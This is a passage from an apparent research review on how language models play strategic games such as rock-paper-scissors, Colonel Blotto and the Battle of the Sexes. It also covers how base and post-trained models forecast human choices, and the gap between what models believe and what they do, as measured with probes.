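In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people. The opponents were programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, and each played for 40 rounds. Against the more sophisticated programs, people's scores were slightly lower and DeepSeek's were much lower, but GPT-5's were higher. To beat a program, a player has to reason one level above it, so beating a level-2 program takes level-3 reasoning. GPT-5's choices fitted the right level against all three opponents, while people's clearly did so only against the simplest one.

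The researchers estimated these levels, and players' beliefs about the opponent, by fitting a model to the choices. At the end of each block of rounds, GPT-5's estimated beliefs were more accurate than those of the 80 people who seemed able to reason at the highest level. But players who adapted to the right level more often didn't score significantly higher, whether they were people, DeepSeek or GPT-5. GPT-5 also had an advantage over people because it saw a written record of the last ten rounds and had as long as it needed to choose, while people had no record and only three seconds.

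*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* reports a similar result using a different method. Its researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same bots. The first three models won more often than people, mainly because they recognised the bots' patterns sooner. By the end of a game against the simpler bots, people won about as often as the strongest models. GPT OSS 120B won less and less as its games went on, perhaps because it couldn't make use of a long record of earlier rounds.

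The programs that best reproduce the stronger models' play track more complex patterns than the one that best reproduces people's play. All of these programs count as level 1, because none accounts for the possibility that the opponent might be tracking the player too. If the programs describe the players' reasoning accurately, the stronger models predicted the bots better than people did while reasoning at the same level. In the one-shot games, by contrast, Llama 4 Maverick reasoned more deeply than people but predicted their play badly.

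The two studies reach different conclusions about how deeply recent OpenAI models reason. Sohail and colleagues put GPT-5 at level 3 against some opponents, while the programs fitted to GPT-5.1 never go beyond level 1. Both results come from fitting behavioral models to the players' choices, and the studies used different opponents and different candidate models. Neither study had GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 forecast the opponent's next throw, which would have been a more direct test.

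### The Colonel Blotto tournament

People did better in a game with far more possible moves. In *Colonel Blotto*, two players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the player who wins more states wins the match. Each entrant submitted one plan by November 2025, and every plan played every other plan once.

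There were three tournaments: one with only human plans, one with a few plans from language models added, and one with 207 plans from people and 207 from 26 models. People took all the top ten places each time. In the last tournament, they averaged 4.63 states per match and the models averaged 4.37.

This result depends partly on which models took part. The 26 models ranged from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each plan in the last tournament played 413 matches, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The published scores imply that human plans averaged about 238 points and the models' plans about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 averaged 291, GPT-5 averaged 277 and o3 averaged 268. So the strongest models did better than the average person, but none of their plans matched the best human ones, which scored between 340 and 357.

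The tournament again shows that deeper reasoning isn't always better. Dagaev and colleagues treat an even split, which gives 11 trips to most states, as level 0. A player who expects it can give up one state and win the other eight by adding a trip to each. At each further level, the player gives up one more state to strengthen the rest. Among the human plans, those at level 4, with five strong states and four weak ones, earned 34 to 44 more points than those at level 0. Plans at levels 1 to 3 did no better than level 0, and plans that gave up more than four states had no reliable advantage.

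About half of the human plans were at level 4, compared with 19% of the models' plans. The models more often stayed close to an even split, and 43% of the numbers they chose ended in 1, probably because dividing 100 trips evenly among nine states gives about 11 each. An opponent who knew this could beat many of their plans by sending 12 trips instead of 11.

People's advantage doesn't seem to come from predicting particular opponents, since they hardly changed their plans when language models joined. Several plans that did well against people also did well against the mixed field. Years of dealing with other people may have taught the entrants which plans tend to work, or they may have avoided the most obvious choices. Nobody recorded what entrants expected, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

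### Familiarity with textbook games

Language models have read about many of these games, so they may be remembering answers instead of working them out. Gao and colleagues asked their models 100 times to write out the instructions for two of the games. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never reproduced those for the 11–20 game. This fits how models have played the two games. Earlier studies had found them reasoning as deeply as people in the beauty contest, while Gao and colleagues found them well behind people in the 11–20 game.

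Teo (2026) turns this into a general theory in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. People depart from the theoretical solution of a game partly because they can't carry out all the reasoning it requires. A model that has read the solution can retrieve it without doing that reasoning, so it won't depart from it in the same way. Teo predicts that models will play close to the theoretical solution in well-known games and make their own, less human kinds of mistakes in new ones.

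Kader and Lee's results with the four-thirds version of the beauty contest support this explanation. The reasoning is the same as in the two-thirds version, except that the numbers rise towards 100 instead of falling towards zero. Most published examples involve falling numbers. Every model's fitted depth dropped sharply in the four-thirds version, in five cases to zero. But people also showed little depth in this version, with a τ of 0.36, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the drop.

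Other results are harder to explain by memory alone. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the beauty contest as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. In the two-thirds game against students of various subjects, the new wording moved Claude Sonnet 4's choice only from 16.2 to 17.0, and GPT-4o's from 22.0 to 22.6. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick were more sensitive to the wording, and Llama picked zero every time in many of the games. This test isn't decisive, because a model might recognise a famous game in disguise. Games that models are less likely to have read about provide stronger evidence. The reasoning models were competitive in Kader and Lee's guessing game, which researchers have studied much less, and the strongest models of 2026 broke even against equilibrium play in the newly generated card games described earlier.

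Familiarity with a game affects forecasts as well as play. Anyone who has read about the beauty contest has probably seen both the solution and the numbers that Nagel's participants picked. A model that has memorized the solution may play too low against ordinary people, as Llama 4 Maverick did, while one that has memorized the experimental results may pick a number close to the winning one without reasoning about the other players. A model's pick in such a well-known game, good or bad, therefore doesn't show how well it would forecast people in an unfamiliar situation.

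The rock-paper-scissors results are less open to this objection, because a model can't learn from a textbook what a particular bot will throw in round 40. But a bot that follows a fixed rule is much easier to predict than a person. To find out how well a model predicts people, researchers need to compare its predictions with people's choices in games it hasn't seen.

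## Language models as forecasters of human choices, before and after post-training

Forecasting human choices is close to what a base model was trained for, since much of the text it learned to predict records what people said and did. Post-training has a different goal, so researchers compare the accuracy of a model's forecasts before and after it.

### Reading a forecast from a model

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. To get a forecast, researchers give the model the rules of a game and a record of play that stops just before a person's decision. They then take the probabilities the model gives to "accept" and "reject". The model also gives some probability to irrelevant words, so researchers rescale the two numbers to add up to 1. If "accept" gets 0.54, "reject" gets 0.36 and everything else gets 0.10, the forecast of acceptance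 is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%.

Shapira and colleagues used this method on their 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. The 10,050 human decisions came from four kinds of game:

- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In persuasion (3,180), a seller describes a new product in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to trust the description and buy.
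- In negotiation (1,182), a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price, and either can walk away.
- In repeated matrix games (3,900), two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a coordination game in which each prefers a different outcome.

The first three datasets come from *GLEE* (2024), a collection of games that people and language models play in ordinary language. The matrix-game data come from an earlier study by Elif Akata and co-authors.

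For each pair of models and each kind of game, Shapira and colleagues checked which model's forecasts correlated better with people's decisions. They excluded pairs in which either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the allowed decisions, and pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. This left 235 comparisons in the repeated games. They also tested the models on one-shot matrix games and on choices between two lotteries.

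| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models normally receive text laid out as a conversation, while base models receive plain text, but this difference doesn't explain the base models' lead in the repeated games. When both models in a pair got plain text, the base model won five times as often as the post-trained one, and the result was about the same when both got the conversation format. The post-trained models also weren't simply mistaking the task for a request to make their own choice. When the instructions asked for a prediction of what a human would do, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

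The base models' lead was also larger among larger models. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The 235 comparisons are not independent, since every pair forecast the same decisions and 97 involve one model family, Qwen. But base models did better in most comparisons within each of the seven largest families.

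### Where post-trained models forecast better

The one-shot games were the 2,416 that Zhu and colleagues had generated. Post-trained models did better on all 12 types of game. In the lottery problems, which involved no other player, people chose between options such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

The same reversal appeared at the start of the repeated games. In the first round, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though the last two leads could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. The matrix games don't allow a similar test, because everyone faces the same situation in the first round.

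Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a *normative bias*, arguing that post-training moves a model's forecasts towards what people should do, which helps only when people actually do it. In the one-shot games, the share of people choosing each option correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium prediction. Post-trained models' forecasts correlated with equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. In repeated games, people respond to how the other player has treated them, so they reward, punish and bluff in ways that a textbook solution leaves out.

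However, Zhu and colleagues found that people didn't follow equilibrium especially closely in the one-shot games either. Post-trained models may have done better there simply because they were better at working out what the payoffs meant. Working out the payoffs reveals any dominant option, for instance, and most people choose dominant options.

### How post-training could change a forecast

A standard form of post-training rewards a model for answers that raters like and penalises it for moving too far from the base model. If π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to answer x, and r(x) is the reward for that answer, the ideal result of this training is

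π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp[r(x)/β],

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The formula resembles the anchored search that Jacob and colleagues used in chess, except that the pull is towards approved answers instead of winning moves.

Suppose someone in a bargaining game has received three greedy offers, and the base model gives a 40% chance that they will accept the next one. If accepting earns 1 more unit of reward than rejecting, and β is 0.5, the forecast becomes

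0.4e² / (0.4e² + 0.6) = 83%.

If people in this position accept 40% of the time, the training has made an accurate forecast badly wrong. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-trained models underestimate spite, retaliation and bluffing in the same way, because raters seldom approve of them.

To account for the results, this explanation must also assume that the pull towards approved answers is stronger in some situations than in others, in a way that doesn't match people's behaviour. If accepting always earned the same extra reward, all forecasts of acceptance would rise, but their order would stay the same. The correlation could fall somewhat as forecasts bunched up near 100%, but probably not by the large amounts in the study. Such variation is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't measure the rewards.

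A simpler possibility is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. The record of a repeated game includes the person's earlier choices, and someone who has rejected three low offers will probably reject a fourth. A model could predict this from the earlier rejections alone, without representing why people retaliate. The first round has no such pattern, and the base models' advantage disappeared there. The study doesn't establish which aspect of repeated play causes the advantage. It would help to know how often the post-trained models lose to a very simple rule, such as predicting that each person will repeat their last choice.

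### What the comparison says about playing strength

Post-training doesn't aim at winning games, so the post-trained model in a pair isn't necessarily the better player, and Shapira and colleagues didn't measure how well either model played. *GLEE* scores language models' earnings in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, so researchers could test how well the same models play these games and how well they predict human choices in them.

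All 120 pairs are also open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers of the strongest closed models usually don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't run the same test on those models. The people in the data were also playing against language models. *GLEE* gave the opponent an ordinary name such as Alice, and Akata and co-authors told their participants that they might face either a person or a machine. People may behave differently after several rounds with another person, which might make the base models' lead larger or smaller.

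### Tests beyond games

Base models also beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison on a much larger data set, though the differences were smaller than in the repeated games. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the records of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and scored the models with a form of log score.

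The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are small by the usual standards in psychology, but the loss was larger in newer models. Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations.

Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, which a log score penalises heavily when that answer is wrong. Binz and colleagues found that the answer given the highest probability was right less often after post-training than before. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, so post-training must also have changed which answers the models gave the highest probability.

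By contrast, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that post-trained models with more than 10 billion parameters consistently forecast human answers better than their base versions. It tested 45 models on questions from 20 data sets, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other topics, and compared each forecast with the shares of people who chose each answer. A perfect forecast scores 100, and one that treats all answers as equally likely scores 0. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9.

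For base models, the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, as Shapira and colleagues had done. They asked post-trained models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%", after finding that this worked much better for those models. A post-trained model may therefore contain information about how people choose that its next-word probabilities don't reflect. The chess program Maia-2 showed a similar gap between what a network represents and what it does. Shapira and colleagues never asked for written percentages, so their study may understate how well post-trained models can forecast human choices.

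How a forecast is read can't explain all of these results, though. Post-trained models predicted choices in one-shot games and lotteries better than base models even when Shapira and colleagues read their probabilities directly. *SimBench* also contains only single questions, while Binz and colleagues used records of whole sessions, in which a model sees a person's earlier answers. All three studies' results would be consistent if post-training helped models predict isolated decisions but made them worse at following one person over time.

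The effect of post-training also depends on how much people agree with one another. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when the answers are evenly split. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions with little disagreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and disappeared at about 0.8. With two possible answers, that is a split of about 76% to 24%. On questions that divided people more evenly, base models did better. The researchers estimate that post-training adds 6.5 points, probably by helping models follow the instructions, and subtracts 1.7 points by making their forecasts too concentrated.

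*SimBench* also found that eight models' forecasting scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Predicting people may depend more on knowing about them than on the kind of calculation that solves games. Eight models are too few to be sure, though, and strong models tend to do well on every test.

Newer closed models predicted people's later behaviour considerably less well than human forecasters did in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026). Both worked from the same long records of what people had done, including their online shopping. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score among the models, 44.55, and most models scored between 32 and 41.

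### Forecasts of people who are too rational or too generous

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. They define a fully rational player as one who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many repetitions. A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so this player prefers it to a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

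The researchers ran the test with and without asking the models to reason step by step. They tested Claude 3 Opus only with reasoning, where its results were similar to Llama 3 70B's. Each cell in the table gives the result without reasoning, then the result with it.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Mean squared error | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.57 |
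| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.41 / 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value, but when GPT-4o reasoned first, it predicted that people would take the better gamble almost every time. Asking it to predict monkeys' choices made its forecasts less rational and closer to what people did.

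Reasoning improved every model's correlation with people's choices, but it increased the squared error for three of the four. After reasoning, a model gave the same answer each time, so its forecast for a problem was either 0% or 100%. If 60% of people take a gamble, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 50% has only 0.01. GPT-4o was the exception, probably because the researchers took just one answer per problem from it both with and without reasoning, so all its forecasts were 0% or 100% in either case.

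People make a similar mistake when they interpret one another's choices. In an earlier experiment, participants saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings almost exactly matched those of a model that treats the chooser as rational. When GPT-4o reasoned through the same task, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned how people expect others to behave instead of how people do behave. They didn't ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so their study doesn't show whether people would have done better than the models.

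The error can also go the other way. In the *dictator game*, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. Since the recipient can't respond, the choice depends only on what the giver wants, and a forecaster doesn't have to guess how the giver expects the recipient to react.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries and asked it how 1,000 people would choose. In the 94 experiments with the standard rules, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average, but GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. The researchers could compare the full range of people's choices with GPT-4's predictions in 41 of these experiments.

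| Amount given | Actual share of people | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that these three choices would be the most popular. It also predicted that people would give less often when the rules let them take money from the other person. But it expected people to give 17.6% on average in that version, when they actually took 16.7%. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) found that GPT-4o was also too optimistic.

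GPT-4 and GPT-4o thus overestimated people's generosity in the dictator game, while GPT-4o overestimated how often people choose the gamble with the higher expected value. A general belief that people are rational and selfish can't explain both errors. The idea that models lean towards whatever they would consider a good answer explains both errors better, since a good answer could mean being generous in the dictator game and maximising expected value in the gambles, which affect no one else. A "normative bias" can therefore be a bias towards what theory recommends or towards what people approve of. These differ in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where equilibrium theory recommends defecting but a rater might well prefer cooperation. Capraro and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made GPT-4 optimistic, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested base models,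 so these studies can't show that post-training caused the errors.

### Learning one person's motives

A forecaster who starts with the wrong idea of people can correct it by watching what a particular person does. The *Social Prediction Game* tests this. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes the original version, in which people see a series of two-by-two games and predict what a player will choose. The payoffs change between games, but the player's motives stay the same.

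Suppose a player is either greedy, and goes for the largest payoff, or cautious, and avoids the smallest one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both types defect, so an observer can't tell them apart. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. The greedy player goes for the stag and risks getting nothing, while the cautious player goes for the hare. An observer who sees this choice can predict the player's moves in later games, including games with different payoffs.

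Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, gave this task to several recent language models. The best were nearly as accurate as people but didn't improve over the rounds. People could also use what they had seen of a player to predict what that player would do in an inspection game, but the models couldn't.

Models and people can therefore predict with similar accuracy while using different methods. The models seem to have relied on what players generally do, while people worked out what the particular player wanted. Working out what a player wants should give better predictions over a long series of games or in a new setting. The result also contrasts with the rock-paper-scissors studies, in which the strongest models recognised bots' patterns sooner than people did. A player's motive is harder to see in past moves than a bot's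 pattern, because the same motive leads to different moves in different games.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference to their forecasts of people in *SimBench*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. If playing well and predicting well drew on the same ability, the extra reasoning should have improved the forecasts. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads models to analyse decisions that most people make by rule of thumb.

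Simulated negotiations give a more extreme example. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had language models play the parties negotiating a new regulation, with an authority deciding for them if they didn't agree within 15 turns. The models agreed in one of 180 negotiations without a reasoning mode and in none of 135 with one. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 made a counter-offer on every turn. Models that kept structured notes on each party's concessions agreed in 141 of 180 negotiations.

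In the United States, about a third of real negotiations over regulations end in full consensus. But Andric had no human data for the same scenarios, and the parties faced no penalty for holding out, so a low rate of agreement could be realistic. Simple programs that gradually conceded as the deadline approached did reach agreement in 14 of 15 negotiations. Andric tested how models behave when standing in for people, and a model might give a better forecast if asked for one directly.

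By contrast, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that longer reasoning brought the way models weighed evidence closer to people's. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tries the buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then guesses which one is different. Longer reasoning also made models much better at drawing conclusions from what they had seen.

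People do well at this task, finding the right button about 61% of the time when even a perfect player would manage only 68%. A model that reasons better therefore behaves more like people here, whereas in the gambles it behaves less like them because people often pass up the option with the higher expected value. Guiomar and colleagues measured how similarly models and people behave, not how well models predict people, but reasoning should likewise help a model predict the decisions that people reason through successfully.

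Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest current models may use extra reasoning better. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found that extra reasoning improved the forecasts of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra but not those of two weaker models. However, those forecasts were about experiments on AI systems and did not involve human habits or mistakes.

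### Training on human choices

Maia predicted chess players well because it learned from their games, and the same approach can work for language models. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. On tasks it hadn't seen, Centaur's forecasts beat the base model's by 0.28 standard deviations on average, which is about twice the size of the loss from ordinary post-training. Further training can therefore make a model's forecasts of people better or worse, depending on what the model learns from it.

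The benefit was smaller in *SimBench*, which is further from Centaur's training data. Centaur scored 8.5, better than the base model but well below the ordinary post-trained version of Llama, which scored 16.6. Ordinary post-training helped most on questions where people agreed, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict a spread of answers. According to Hu and colleagues, nobody has yet combined the two advantages.

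Success on one set of experiments doesn't guarantee success on another, as Centaur's failure to match people in the 11–20 game showed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers need to examine a model's training data before drawing conclusions from its predictions. A model may do well on a supposedly new experiment because the experiment closely resembles one in its training data.

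*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) examines what a more capable starting model adds by comparing fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, trained on the data used for Centaur. Even small models could learn to predict people's choices in experiments like those in the training data, where size was not the limiting factor. Larger models did better on experiments unlike the training data. General ability may therefore help a model apply what it has learned about people to new situations, even if it can't replace data on how they choose.

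## From forecast to move in language models

A model that predicts other players well can still play badly if it doesn't act on its predictions. People often don't act on theirs either, as the experiments comparing choices with stated beliefs showed. The problem is easier to study in language models, because researchers can give a model a correct forecast or look inside it for information that doesn't appear in its output.

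### A partner who takes turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on the *Battle of the Sexes*, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. In the usual story, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. GPT-4's payoff comes first in each cell.

| GPT-4's choice | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
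|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns. The researchers therefore paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternates between football and ballet. GPT-4 picked football every time. It earned 10 points in each odd round, when the program also picked football, and nothing in each even round, when the program picked ballet. Over ten rounds, this gives GPT-4 50 points and the program 35. If GPT-4 had alternated in step with the program, both would have scored 85.

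GPT-4 could predict the program's moves, though. When the researchers also asked it to predict the next move, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it read the same record as an outside observer.

Insisting on football could make sense if the partner might eventually give in, since GPT-4 would then earn 10 points in every round. But the instructions said the game would last ten rounds, so insisting in round 10 had no future benefit. A player who expects ballet in that round and picks football gives up 7 points.

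The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before making its own, a method they call *social chain-of-thought*. With this method, GPT-4 took turns from round 5, which raised its total to 71 points. Asking for a forecast can improve play even when the forecast is useless, as the inspection game showed. But GPT-4 probably used its predictions here, because it started to coordinate in the same round that they became correct.

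In one experiment, 195 people each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, either with ordinary GPT-4 or with the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the version that predicted first and scored significantly more. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores hardly changed. People were also more likely to mistake the version that predicted first for a human. Predicting first therefore helped GPT-4 coordinate with people, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate its predictions were.

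Some later models coordinated without this help. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4o agents did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated.

### Predicting a player and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most tests of theory of mind in language models miss this problem. They call the ability to predict another agent's actions *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt to that agent *functional theory of mind*. They measure the first by how often a model's predictions are right and the second by regret, which here means how much less the model earns per round than it would with the best possible response to that partner.

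They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best response to the model's predictions. This regret is the forecast loss defined earlier, and the rest of the model's regret is its response loss.

Their simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who makes the same throw every time. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so a player who throws at random has a regret of about 1. The table also includes a simple program that learns by counting past moves and results.

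| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, post-trained | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, post-trained | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, reasoning model | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The base version of Llama 2 70B predicted almost every throw its opponent made but played about as badly as if it had thrown at random. Random throws can't be exploited, but a player has little reason to give up likely wins for that safety against an opponent who has thrown rock 50 times in a row.

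One possible explanation is that a base model mostly continues patterns in text. It predicts rock for the opponent because the opponent has thrown only rock, and it plays a mixture of throws because its own record is mixed. If that is right, the model predicts both players' throws in the same way, without working out which throw would win.

Riemer and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of three sizes of Llama 2. At each size, the post-trained version predicted less accurately but had lower regret. Unlike the comparison by Shapira and colleagues, this one includes scores for both play and prediction from the same models. The results suggest that post-training can improve play while making forecasts worse, though the differences in regret are within the margin of error and the opponents were very simple.

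Asking for a prediction first solved the problem for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral. In the Battle of the Sexes, against a partner who always made the same choice, Mixtral's regret was 2.06 when it chose without a prediction and 2.08 when it was first given its own prediction. Those predictions were right 97% of the time, and acting on them would have reduced the regret to 0.18.

Llama 3 70B did poorly even when the instructions stated its partner's next move. Its regret was 0.24 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.34 in the Battle of the Sexes, compared with 0.08 and 0.21 for the counting program, which had to learn everything from experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, telling the model to maximise its reward lowered its regret only from 0.84 to 0.77, but when the payoffs were also removed from the instructions, its regret fell to 0.24. Llama 3 seems to have had trouble combining a long record, a set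 of payoffs and a forecast, even though all three were correct.

The reasoning model, by contrast, beat the repetitive opponent almost every time but predicted only 64% of the opponent's throws. A player can learn that paper keeps winning without predicting that the opponent will throw rock. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model predicted 89% of the moves of a partner who copied its last move, but it played very badly, with a regret of 4.79. Predicting such a partner's next move isn't enough to play well, because the player also has to consider how its own choice will affect later rounds.

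Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants only a forecast and will make their own decision doesn't need the model to act on that forecast.

### Beliefs inside the model

These experiments rely on what a model says when asked for a prediction, which may differ from the information it has when it chooses. Sobotka and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, using three kinds of game:

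- In repeated two-by-two games, the opponent chooses between actions A and B with fixed probabilities that the model has to infer.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds.
- In *The Chameleon*, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

To read a model's beliefs, the researchers recorded its internal activity just before it chose an action. They trained linear probes, like those in the chess studies, on this activity to predict the hidden fact, such as how often the opponent plays A. They also asked the model for this fact directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in *The Chameleon*, for which the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

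A *belief* in this sense is the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can find, whether or not the model uses it. The researchers calculated what the models would have earned in 1,000 two-by-two games if they had chosen the best response to this belief. Their payoff would have been higher in about 95% of the games.

Llama covered only 34% of the distance between random and perfect play. Of the remaining 66 points, about 63 were response loss and fewer than 3 were forecast loss. The researchers found the same pattern using the models' stated beliefs instead of the probe. This answers the objection that the probe made the forecasts itself by counting the opponent's past moves, which is easy in these games.

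Part of this loss has little to do with forecasting. The payoffs were random numbers from 0 to 10, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. Any belief about the opponent leads to the right choice in such games, but if the models fell short in 95% of all games, they must have fallen short in most of these too. The 95% includes games in which a model gave only a small probability to the worse action, but the main result also held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

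The label of an action also affected the models' choices. When the best response to Llama's belief was called A, Llama often chose it with a probability above 90%. When the best response was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first made no difference, so Llama favoured the letter A rather than the first option. Stating the belief in the instructions reduced this bias and strongly affected the models' choices in general, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

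The researchers also changed the beliefs directly, a technique called *steering*. A probe identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to, say, an opponent who plays A more often. Pushing the activity in that direction should make the model act as if it faced such an opponent. In the two-by-two games, steering moved the model's choices towards those it makes against a real opponent of that kind in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

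So the beliefs influence the models' choices, but only weakly. The probe may find only part of the representation of the opponent that the models act on, in which case the steering results would understate how much the models' real beliefs affect what they do. This wouldn't affect the payoff comparison, which involves no steering.

The problem also occurs in tasks without opponents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), gpt-oss-20b moved around a simple grid. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still tried to go that way. Some failures in games may therefore come from a general difficulty in acting on information rather than a specific one with other players.

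Better forecasts do sometimes go with better moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* found that in most of its repeated games, a model that had identified its opponent correctly was more likely to choose the best action. Correct identification mattered most when the best response was to cooperate. Against an opponent that copied the model's last move, the model was wrong about its opponent in almost half of the rounds, but when it was right, it learned to cooperate in return.

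### Stronger models

Sobotka and colleagues couldn't look inside closed models, so they compared each model's choices with its stated beliefs. The mismatch had almost disappeared in two-by-two games, where GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by following its stated belief in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions to choose from, this rose to 28.1%.

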